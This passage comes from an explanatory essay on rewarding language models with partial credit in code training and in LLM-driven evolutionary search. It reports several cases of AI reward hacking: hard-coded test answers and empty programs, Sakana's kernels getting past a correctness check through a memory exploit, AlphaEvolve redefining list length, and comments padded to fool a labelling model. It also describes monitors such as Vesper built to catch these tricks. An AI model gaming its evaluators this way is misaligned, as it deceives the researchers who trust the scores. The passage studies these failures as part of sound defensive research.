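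Ensuring that the best candidate keeps the top score would not be enough for evolutionary search. In the four-bit trap, 1111 has the highest score, yet most searches that flip one bit at a time end at 0000. The outcome depends on how the score ranks the incomplete candidates along the way, which the theorem does not address. The same applies when a language model in training writes a whole program and receives a single reward for the share of tests it passes.

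## Language models trained on the share of tests passed

Researchers often use reinforcement learning to teach language models to program. The model writes complete programs for a problem, the programs run on the problem's tests, and training makes the better-scoring programs more likely. The simplest form of partial credit is the pass rate, the share of tests a program passes. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), for example, trains models to maximise the pass rate on hidden tests. The alternative is an all-or-nothing reward, usually called a binary reward.

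### From test results to an update

Many of these projects use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the model writes a group of programs, typically between 8 and 32. Each program gets a reward r, and the computer compares it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

A is called the program's advantage. Training makes the model more likely to write programs with a positive advantage and less likely to write programs with a negative one, and a larger advantage leads to a stronger adjustment.

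If all the programs in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens whenever all of them fail. If each program has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains no correct program 85 per cent of the time.

Partial credit fills this gap, but it can push the model toward a wrong method. In the earlier example of finding the largest number in a list, program A returned the last item and passed eight of ten tests, while program B used the right method with one wrong starting value and passed five. The table gives the advantages under both rewards for two groups of four programs that a model might write. The first group contains A twice, B once, and a program that passes three tests. In the second group, a correct program replaces the one that passes three.

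| Program | First group, pass rate | First group, all-or-nothing | Second group, pass rate | Second group, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (each copy) | +0.94 | 0 | +0.14 | −0.58 |
| B | −0.47 | 0 | −1.54 | −0.58 |
| Passes three tests | −1.41 | 0 | – | – |
| Correct | – | – | +1.26 | +1.73 |

In the first group, training on the pass rate makes the model more likely to write A and less likely to write B. In the second, it still makes A slightly more likely, even though the model has found a correct program. It also strongly penalises B, which shares most of its text with a correct program, so the update may make correct programs less likely too.

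### Pass rates compared with all-or-nothing rewards

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards while keeping the other training settings fixed. They trained three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench (two collections of programming puzzles), then tested the trained models on 403 newer problems. Each run made 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 programs per problem.

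They trained all three models with GRPO. For the main one, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they also tried RLOO, which compares each program's score with the average score of the others and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes every test.

| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
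|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward scored higher in all four comparisons at pass@16, but by only about two points. With GRPO, the main model solved 15 test problems only after all-or-nothing training and 8 only after pass-rate training. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The results are therefore better evidence that training on pass rates brought no lasting benefit than that it did harm.

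With GRPO, pass rates did help the main model improve faster early in training, but the all-or-nothing run then caught up. The early gain was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn small differences between partly correct programs into large advantages. By the end, the two GRPO versions agreed on 97 per cent of the training problems, so pass rates had not made a large set of harder problems solvable.

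Two adjusted versions did no better. Giving harder tests more weight gave a pass@1 of 40.4 and a pass@16 of 55.3. Using pass rates for the first third of training and all-or-nothing rewards for the rest gave 40.6 and 57.8, nearly the same as using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

### More rewards, little direction

Li and colleagues found that programs often passed some tests and failed others, so a pass rate could add information beyond whether a program passed every test. Among groups whose rewards were not all identical, 77.5 per cent contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2 per cent of the programs scored between 0 and 1.

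Li and colleagues then tested whether those rewards pushed the model toward correct solutions. They took an early version of the model from a pass-rate training run and found problems on which every program in its group had failed, since partial credit should help most there. For 392 of these problems, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct reference solution. On each problem, they made one small update to the model using the group's pass rates and measured whether the reference solution had become more likely.

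The changes clustered tightly around zero. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct solution to the group, the update made the reference noticeably more likely under either reward. They also made updates from one program at a time and plotted the results for 20 problems. In many groups, updates from some programs raised the reference's probability and updates from others lowered it, so their effects tended to cancel.

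This test tracks a single correct solution, written by a different model, but most programming problems have many. An update could make another correct solution more likely without affecting the reference. Adding a copy of the reference to the group also makes success rather easy. Still, a weak push toward correct programs would explain why the early gains didn't last.

### Wrong methods that outscored fixable programs

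One problem gives a grid of whole numbers and asks the program to compute, for each entry, the product of all the others modulo 12,345. One program relied on dividing very large integers. It ran out of time on some tests but passed 84 per cent overall, so it got a high advantage. Another program, which Li and colleagues considered closer to a correct solution, contained a logical error and scored lower. Training on pass rates would make the slow method more likely and the closer attempt less likely.

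To find out how common this was, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference solution and classify the fault. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch would probably fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core method, was tailored to the tests, or was too slow. This split is close to the distinction between nearly right and structurally wrong programs.

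Of the 392 problems, 318 had both harmful and helpful programs. On 116 of those 318 (36.5 per cent), the best-scoring harmful program outscored the best-scoring helpful one. On 225 of the 392 (57.4 per cent), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one, so the same update encouraged a wrong method and discouraged a fixable program.

A language model did this labelling, and its instructions included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced its judgment. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the labelling with several sets of instructions, one of which left out the pass rate, and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The share of problems on which a harmful program scored best stayed between 28.8 and 37.4 per cent. The share with opposing updates ranged from 21.5 to 57.5 per cent, and the original figure is at the top of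 that range. Both judges are language models, so their agreement doesn't show that a programmer would agree.

The second measure also sets a low bar, because two programs out of 16 are enough to count as a conflict. On the first measure, even with the original labels, the best fixable program ranked at least as high as the best wrong-method program on 202 of 318 problems. So the pass rate usually didn't rank the wrong-method program higher, but it did so often enough to be an unreliable guide.

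### Cardinality bias

Pass rates may also mislead because most test suites contain too many easy tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop this explanation in *Beyond Binary* and propose a method called VeRPO to correct the problem.

Suppose each test j has a weight w_j, and a program's reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. Equal weights give the ordinary pass rate. Let ρ_j be the share of the group's programs that pass test j. The average reward can be added up test by test instead of program by program, which gives

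average reward = w_1ρ_1 + w_2ρ_2 + … + w_mρ_m

A program has to beat this average to get a positive advantage. When most tests are easy, they account for most of the average because there are so many of them. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias. It can persist even when each hard test has a larger weight than each easy one.

The skew toward easy tests is large in practice. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the problem collection TACO before any training. Here a test counts as easy if over 80 per cent of the model's programs passed it. On 53 per cent of the problems, more than 90 per cent of the tests were easy. In two other collections, the figures were 58 and 57 per cent. Training made the skew worse, because tests of medium difficulty became easy as the model improved.

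VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a program's advantage from these rewards is the sum of w_j(p_j − ρ_j) over all the tests, where p_j is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 if it fails. A test that every program passes contributes nothing. But if nearly every program passes a large batch of easy tests, a program that fails some of them can lose more advantage than it gains by passing a hard one.

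### Density-corrected weights

VeRPO gives each test the weight

w_j = exp(−2ρ_j) / (approximate number of tests with a similar pass rate)

The top part gives harder tests more weight, up to about seven times as much. The bottom part makes a hundred tests of similar difficulty together count roughly as much as one. VeRPO recalculates the weights for every group, so they change as the model learns. Fitness sharing, mentioned earlier, is an older counterpart from evolutionary search.

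Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with 100 easy tests, which 95 per cent of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20 per cent pass. The table compares two incomplete programs.

| Scoring rule | Passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones | Passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| More weight for hard tests | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

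In the second row, a hard test counts about four and a half times as much as an easy one, but the 40 extra easy tests still outweigh the five hard ones. Dividing by the number of similar tests reverses the ranking.

Whether the second program should score higher depends on why it passed the hard tests. VeRPO's weights reward unusual successes, whether or not they come from a sound method. In the earlier task of deciding whether each number from 1 to 1,000 is prime, suppose 95 per cent of the programs pass the tests on non-primes and 20 per cent pass the tests on primes. The weights would give 0.15 to a program that always answers "no" and 0.67 to one that always answers "yes", although neither uses the number. If "yes" became common, the weights would shift back.

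VeRPO therefore also keeps an all-or-nothing reward for passing the full test suite. This reward shrinks slightly with each additional attempt the model needs.

### Results with and without the full-pass reward

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems. In their main comparison, the model could make up to four attempts at each problem, with feedback from the tests after each one. They tested it on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The model reached a pass@1 of 31.61 per cent when trained using ordinary GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward, 29.41 per cent with raw pass rates alone as the reward, and 40.44 per cent with the full VeRPO method.

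They also tested the parts of the method separately:

| Partial credit | On its own | Together with VeRPO's full-pass reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68 |
| Raw pass rate | 29.41 | 35.75 |
| More weight for hard tests | 35.23 | 35.11 |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.62 | 40.44 |

VeRPO beats ordinary GRPO by 8.83 points. Without its partial credit, it still leads by 3.07 points, which must come from other differences between the methods, such as the preference for fewer attempts. The other 5.76 points come from VeRPO's weighted partial credit. Adding a raw pass rate to the full-pass reward gains only 1.07 points. The comparison has no margins of error, so a gain that small could be noise.

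Codeforces was also the benchmark on which VeRPO did best. Averaged over all six benchmarks, it beat all-or-nothing training by 3.12 points with up to four attempts and by 1.26 points with one.

Wang and colleagues write that giving hard tests extra weight did worse on its own than all-or-nothing training, especially on the harder benchmarks. Their figures support this for two of the three benchmarks they name, but on Codeforces the extra weighting scored 35.23 and all-or-nothing training scored 31.61. Correcting for the number of easy tests may therefore be less essential than they suggest, although it improved the results further.

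### Why reweighting helped in only one study

In both studies, rewarding the raw pass rate did little for the final result. Their results differ on whether reweighting the tests helps, but they tested different weights. Li and colleagues measured difficulty before training, using programs from three models, and sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard. The labels stayed the same throughout training, and the scheme didn't correct for the number of easy tests. It is therefore closer to the scheme in the third row of the table than to VeRPO, and the third-row scheme also gained almost nothing when the full-pass reward was in place. Li and colleagues' scheme was also a best guess at the one used for Xiaomi's MiMo model, because the details of that scheme are not fully public.

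The number of attempts probably matters as well. Li and colleagues gave the model one attempt at each problem, and in that setting VeRPO's average lead was only 1.26 points. With four attempts, partial credit can show which revision improved the result, information that a single reward at the end doesn't provide.

The third difference is the full-pass reward. Under a raw pass rate, a program that passes 99 of 100 tests gets almost the same reward as a correct one. Adding VeRPO's full-pass reward to the raw pass rate raised the Codeforces result from 29.41 to 35.75. Li and colleagues used the two rewards one after the other rather than together.

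Model size is a less likely explanation, because VeRPO also beat all-or-nothing training by 3.53 points on average with Qwen3-4B, one of the models in Li and colleagues' study. The most useful next experiment would be to run VeRPO's weights in Li and colleagues' single-attempt setup, with and without the full-pass reward, to see how much each difference contributes.

### Projects that refused partial credit

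In 2025 Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 24,000 problems. A program earned a reward only if it passed every sampled test within the time limit. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that this rule was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple cases. For problems with many tests, the team used the 15 hardest, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* says they chose by input complexity.

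*DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, Agentica's documentation for the model, describes filtering the problems by difficulty before training, which reduced the number of groups in which every attempt failed. This avoids misleading partial scores, but the model gets no practice on problems that are still far beyond it. DeepCoder solved 60.6 per cent of problems on LiveCodeBench, compared with 53.0 per cent for the model it started from. This is good evidence that an all-or-nothing reward can work, but weaker evidence about partial credit, because the documentation doesn't compare DeepCoder with a version trained that way.

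In *Agnostics* (2025), Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues tried partial credit, then abandoned it, while training small models to write less common programming languages such as Fortran and OCaml. They first gave some reward to programs that ran without errors but produced wrong output, or that passed only the public tests. The models were very likely to exploit either reward, for example by writing empty programs or hard-coding the public tests' answers. A score based only on visible tests can't catch hard-coded answers, so *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, holds some tests back.

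Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues returned to an all-or-nothing reward and found that a model could start learning when only 0.09 per cent of its programs were correct. One of their training runs may test 150,000 programs, so about 135 would succeed at that rate without any improvement. A few successes can therefore be enough to start training, at least when a project can run that many attempts. They also added advice about the programming language to the model's instructions, which helped it produce its first correct programs.

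### Credit for printing anything

Sijwali and Saha (2026) took the opposite approach in *SecureCodeRL* and rewarded every stage on the way to a working program. A program gets 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. Only the last 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. This staged score makes up 60 per cent of the total reward, and a security check makes up the other 40.

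About a quarter of failed programs printed nothing. Some of these read the input and did a calculation but left out the command to print the result. Such a program may be one line from correct, so it makes sense to score it above one with broken syntax. But the scheme gives a program more credit for printing "0" every time than for doing the right calculation and forgetting to print it. If the security check finds nothing wrong, the program that prints "0" gets a total reward of 0.76 out of 1.

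Sijwali and Saha don't report that their model learned to do this, but their pilot was too small to show much either way. They tested each version on 20 problems. The best version produced valid syntax on 12, up from 9 before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on only one problem. They plan a larger evaluation and a comparison with an all-or-nothing reward.

### A squared score that beat all-or-nothing rewards

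*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to revise their own programs, did get better results from partial credit without a separate full-pass reward. The tests ran in order, and the reward was the square of the fraction a program passed before its first failure. A program that gets halfway through earns 0.25, and one that gets nine tenths of the way earns 0.81.

Squaring the scores can change which programs training encourages, even though it keeps their ranking the same. Suppose four programs get 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 of the way through the tests. The average is 0.4, so the first two programs have positive advantages. After squaring, the average is 0.27 and the second program scores 0.25, so its advantage becomes negative and training encourages only the first.

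Fu and colleagues compared three rewards by training the same model, Qwen3-4B-2507, on the same data:

| Training reward | Solved on LiveCodeBench v5 | Solved on LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Share of tests before the first failure | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| The same share, squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

The partial credit here was different from Li and colleagues', so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Scoring stops at the first failure, so a program can't make up for an early mistake by passing many later tests. In the largest-number example, program A would score 0 if a shuffled list came first and 0.64 if both shuffled lists came last. The order of the tests therefore acts as a kind of weighting, and a poor order could still favour a wrong method.

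The all-or-nothing reward also hardly improved the model in this experiment, perhaps because the model rarely produced a correct program to learn from. Fu and colleagues used groups of 8 programs, half as many as Li and colleagues. If each program has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, all 8 fail 66 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a group of 16. Much of the training also consisted of revising programs the model had already got wrong. Partial credit may help more under these conditions, though Fu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary pass rate or larger groups.

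### Checklists graded by another model

Many tasks have no tests to run, so researchers sometimes have a second language model grade each answer against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain. Adding up the ticked items gives partial credit much like a pass rate, except that each item depends on the grader's judgment. That judgment can be unstable. When Li and colleagues removed only the pass rate from DeepSeek-R1's instructions, its labels changed enough that the share of problems with opposing updates fell from 57 to 42 per cent. Models can also learn to exploit a grader. In experiments on mathematics, models earned high scores from some learned graders by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Wang and colleagues used AceCodeRM-7B, a 2025 grader that scores programs directly instead of using a checklist, to train a model that could make several attempts. After about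 190 updates, the share of programs that were actually correct collapsed. They think the grader gave misleading scores to programs unlike those it had learned from. A rubric makes the grading criteria explicit, but a model in training can still find answers that score well without doing the task.

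## Evolutionary search in which a language model writes the changes

Reinforcement learning on test results changes the language model itself. An evolutionary search can instead leave the model unchanged and use it to revise candidate solutions, in place of random mutation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and open-source versions such as OpenEvolve work this way.

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, the code that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, divide the loop into five stages:

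1. Select. The system draws one or more parents from a database of earlier programs, with better odds for higher scores.
2. Prompt. It combines the parent's code with the problem description and instructions for improving it.
3. Edit. The language model replies with a change to the code.
4. Evaluate. The evaluator runs the new program and gives it a score.
5. Store. The program and its score go into the database, so it can become a parent later.

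Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. The researchers usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object rather than programs that output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starts from the best object so far, and receives the score of the best one it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a quick search through millions of candidates.

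### Informed changes

Unlike random mutation, a language model can take into account what the code is for. It can read the parent program and the user's advice, so information that isn't in the score can also guide the search. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve had to make a certain set of points as small as possible, but its sets stayed much larger than the best known one. The researchers then told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found smaller sets and eventually matched that size.

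Informed changes also make it easier for the search to escape some structurally wrong programs. In the earlier example of finding the largest number in a list, program A returned the last item, and random edits would probably have broken it before they improved it. A language model could replace it with a correct program in a single edit. It could also identify the wrong starting value in program B, which used the right method.

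But the same ability makes more exploits possible. GenProg could only delete, copy and rearrange existing statements, while a language model can write new code that interferes with the scoring.

A language model's informed guesses may also be too similar to one another. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that the cheaper models' ideas were worse on average but more varied.

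### Google's advice on partial credit and penalties

Google Cloud's evaluator guide recommends different scores for different kinds of failure. If a program doesn't run or breaks a security rule, the evaluator should return −10,000 or −100,000, and AlphaEvolve will ignore the program. If it runs but fails some tests, its score should be the fraction it passes, such as 0.8 for four out of five. If it breaks a constraint, the guide recommends a soft penalty that shrinks as the program gets closer to meeting the constraint, even when the constraint is absolute. The guide also recommends −10,000 or −100,000 as a penalty for gaming.

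Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a companion page, warns that AlphaEvolve may reach a higher total score by ignoring a soft penalty. Suppose the task is to lay four rods end to end in a box 100 cm long without overlap, and the score is their total length. The table compares three ways of penalizing overlap.

| Arrangement | Total length | Overlap | Score with a penalty of 0.9 per cm | Score with a penalty of 1.1 per cm | Score with −10,000 for any overlap |
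|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slight overlap | 101 | 1 | 100.1 | 99.9 | −10,000 |
| Four 100 cm rods in the same place | 400 | 300 | 130 | 70 | −10,000 |

Each centimetre of overlap makes room for one more centimetre of rod, so overlapping raises the score whenever the penalty is below 1 per centimetre. At 1.1, the legal arrangement scores highest and the nearly legal one scores slightly lower, which is the kind of guidance Google recommends. With the flat penalty, the legal arrangement also scores highest, but a slight overlap scores no better than a complete one.

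The right penalty is obvious here, but on an unsolved problem nobody knows in advance how much a violation can raise the score. The companion page advises raising the penalty substantially. If that fails, it suggests an option unavailable with random mutation, which is to tell the model in the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.

An evaluator can give partial credit for incomplete work and penalize gaming harshly only if it can distinguish the two. The companion page recommends checking for forbidden functions, for changes outside the code that AlphaEvolve may edit, and for different outputs from the same input. It also treats finishing within microseconds as a sign of a hard-coded answer. The program that returned its input instead of sorting it would pass the first three checks. It would finish in microseconds, but so would a correct sort of three numbers,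 so the timing check couldn't distinguish them and the program would still get 0.8.

So the large penalties work against exploits that someone has foreseen, but a structurally wrong program can keep earning partial credit. The companion page also advises checking the winners on held-out data after the experiment. That check could expose the false sort, but only after the search had used up its budget building on it.

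### Reward hacks in mathematicians' experiments

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers call reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern", but they don't report how many experiments it affected. They work at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

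One user said AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list in which the system "updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve had no access to the evaluator's code, but an evaluator has to use whatever object a program returns, and if that object gives the wrong length, the score will be wrong.

Before an experiment started, a critique agent (a language model instructed to look for flaws) compared the experiment's set-up with known patterns of reward hacking. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent was effective at finding common problems, but new hacks still often appeared during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The new hacks are unsurprising, because the agent examined the experiment before the evolved programs existed.

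The mathematicians learned to start with short trial runs. They looked at pictures of the resulting constructions, closed any loophole they found, and started again.

Users also had to decide when to give partial credit. One user wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found the standard number of cuts but then had no measure of progress towards using one fewer. The user considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but noted that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could try incomplete solutions while still preferring complete ones. However, the penalty doesn't make a solution that misses 1 per cent of the edges any easier to complete.

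Partial credit worked better when Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They used a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders, and found that this made the search faster and more successful than counting the cylinders that touched and rejecting any illegal arrangement. A small gap is probably a better sign of progress here than a small number of missed edges, because the search can often close the gap by moving the cylinders slightly.

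Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the verifier could check only a finite set of points. The function cos(20πx), for example, equals 1 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but falls to −1 halfway between them. A verifier that checked only those points would accept it. Unreliable answers from cheap language models created other loopholes.

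### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim that some of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions.

Outside users soon found that some of the results were false. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Sakana then issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), which said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A longer extract in Scrapbox's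 *AI CUDA Engineer* adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and said it had strengthened the evaluation and was revising its paper.

Removing partial credit would not have prevented this. A kernel that avoids the correctness check doesn't have to do the calculation, so it can be faster than any kernel that does. Ranking by speed then puts it first.

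### How one inflated score spreads

An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single test, because later candidates inherit it. It can spread quickly under OpenEvolve's standard settings, which Ishibashi and colleagues also used. The database has five separate populations, called islands, of up to five programs each. The system draws 70 per cent of parents from the top fifth of the scores, which on a full island is a single program, and the others from the rest.

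Suppose legitimate programs score about 2.6 and one program scores 10 billion by exploiting a loophole. It immediately becomes the parent of 70 per cent of the new programs on its island, and a legitimate program that improves the score from 2.60 to 2.63 won't displace it. If every child keeps the loophole and replaces the weakest legitimate program, the island will contain only programs with the loophole after about five more attempts. After every 50 programs, the system copies the best ones to neighbouring islands. Even if the loophole spreads only one island at a time, it can reach all five within 200 programs.

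Luck can also inflate a score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. A new version becomes the base for the next rewrite only if it beats the best score so far. Scores vary from run to run, so a worse version can win by chance. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one such mistake can derail the rest of the search. Later rewrites then start from the worse version and have to beat its lucky score.

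### Vesper's separate check of each candidate

Ishibashi and colleagues designed a framework called Vesper to stop exploits from spreading. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate coding agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the agent flags a program as an exploit, Vesper excludes it from the pool of parents.

They tested it on a standard problem, placing 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve's result is 2.6358. Each setting had two runs, with a budget of 40 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) that also had to cover the checks. In half of the settings, the agents writing the programs could look up earlier attempts.

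| Model writing the programs | Could look up earlier attempts | Programs flagged as exploits | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

In the table from Ishibashi and colleagues, the stronger model's best valid score was the same or lower with the check, which doesn't support their claim that the check improved its results. They attribute the weaker model's lower scores to the check using tokens that could have gone to generating more programs, when there were no exploits to catch. Two runs per setting are too few to give small differences much weight.

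The search therefore found an excellent packing despite the exploits. It may have found the packing before an exploit took over, or on an island that the exploit hadn't reached.

The check did make the reported winner more trustworthy. Without it, the stronger model's highest scores exceeded 10 billion, and the researchers had to discard everything above 3 to find the best valid result. They could do this because they knew roughly what a good packing scores. On a new problem, researchers might not know the limit, and even here a false score of 2.65 would have passed the cutoff and looked like a discovery.

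The stronger model also appears to have produced more exploits. The weaker model flagged the exploits in every setting and could have missed some. But without a check, the weaker model's highest scores stayed below 2.636, which suggests that it had not found the huge exploits. This comparison covers only two models on one task.

### Puzzles filed under skills they didn't need

A language model that checks candidates can be misled. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from ACES, a system that Pourcel and colleagues built in 2024 to generate varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote each puzzle and its solution. Another decided which of ten programming skills the puzzle required, and this label determined the puzzle's place in an archive. The aim was to fill the archive with puzzles for all 1,024 combinations of skills.

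In one experiment, Pourcel and colleagues started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model began to add comments listing skills such as string manipulation, even when the code was simple and didn't involve them. The labelling model then included those skills in its labels. Most of the archive filled up, so the puzzles appeared more varied than they were. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

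Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, had a similar problem. The score was a classifier's estimate of how likely an answer was to be unsafe. Some evolved prompts were so unusual that the classifier made errors too, rating safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The researchers replaced the numerical score with a judge that compared candidates, which was harder to exploit.

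### Evolution strategies and gradient-based training

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues present evidence that evolutionary methods are less prone to reward hacking than gradient-based reinforcement learning. They trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters with evolution strategies. At each step, they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to each copy's parameters, and scored the copies' answers. They then moved the original model's parameters toward those of the copies that scored above average and away from those of the copies that scored below average.

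In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length received full reward. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes wrote short strings of nonsense symbols when the reward included little or no penalty for drifting from the original model. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without such a penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in those runs.

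They suggest this is because evolution strategies reward a neighbourhood of similar models. Suppose an exploit scores 1, but only 3 of the 30 noisy copies still reproduce it and the other 27 score 0.2. The average is 0.28. If a legitimate method still scores 0.85 after small changes, the search will favour it. But this does not protect against exploits that survive such changes. A model that answers "no" to every question about prime numbers will probably still do so after a little noise.

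The evidence is also thin. The main comparison includes only eight runs with evolution strategies. If a quarter of such runs led to reward hacking, there would still be a 10 per cent chance that all eight avoided it. Qiu and colleagues say there is still no direct evidence for their broader explanation, which is that noise in the parameters smooths out an uneven reward.

A later test casts doubt on some of their other results. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, they had reported large gains over GRPO, such as 37.3 per cent against 14.8 per cent for one small model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used their code on two small models and found evolution strategies within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but not ahead of it. It also links the method to models losing abilities they already had. These findings don't directly concern reward hacking, but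 if the original study used GRPO poorly, its comparison of reward hacking may also be unfair.

Other studies show that gaming doesn't require gradient-based training. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, language models repeatedly revised code using scores from visible tests, while the researchers kept a set of more realistic tasks hidden. The visible score rose without any gain on the hidden tasks in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up kernels and 46.8 per cent of attempts at a set of algorithm problems. The rate increased from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. Asking the agent to criticise its own work lowered the rate for kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but didn't help consistently on the algorithm problems. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks.

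The way a search selects candidates may affect how often it produces reward hacking. AIDE² kept rewrites according to scores that the agent under revision couldn't see. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on kernels, which had played no part in selection. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel ran faster on its own but the gain didn't carry over to a real training program. The original agent did this in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent) and the final agent in 12 (32 per cent). The researchers can't tell which rewrites caused the improvement. One rewrite added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that hidden data would decide the score, so the instructions may have mattered as well as the selection.

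Dharna and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning and evolutionary search routinely find similar exploits. In one of their examples, a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk slid along on its hips, much as an evolved six-legged robot had flipped onto its back to move without using its feet. But the humanoid's training method combined reinforcement learning with ideas from evolutionary search, so the example doesn't cleanly compare the two.

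When AlphaEvolve finds an exploit, the exploit is in a program that people can read and delete, and the language model that wrote the program doesn't change. GRPO and evolution strategies change the model's parameters, so the model may keep an exploit it learned in training and use it on other tasks.

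## Choosing parents by single tests or by novelty instead of a total score

In the earlier ten-test example, program A, which returned the last item of a list, drove out program B, which was one edit away from returning the largest. Researchers have designed several selection rules that can keep candidates like B without changing the tests. Some compare candidates one test at a time, and others reward a candidate for behaving differently from the rest.

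### Lexicase selection

Lee Spector proposed lexicase selection in 2012. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, describe how it chooses a parent:

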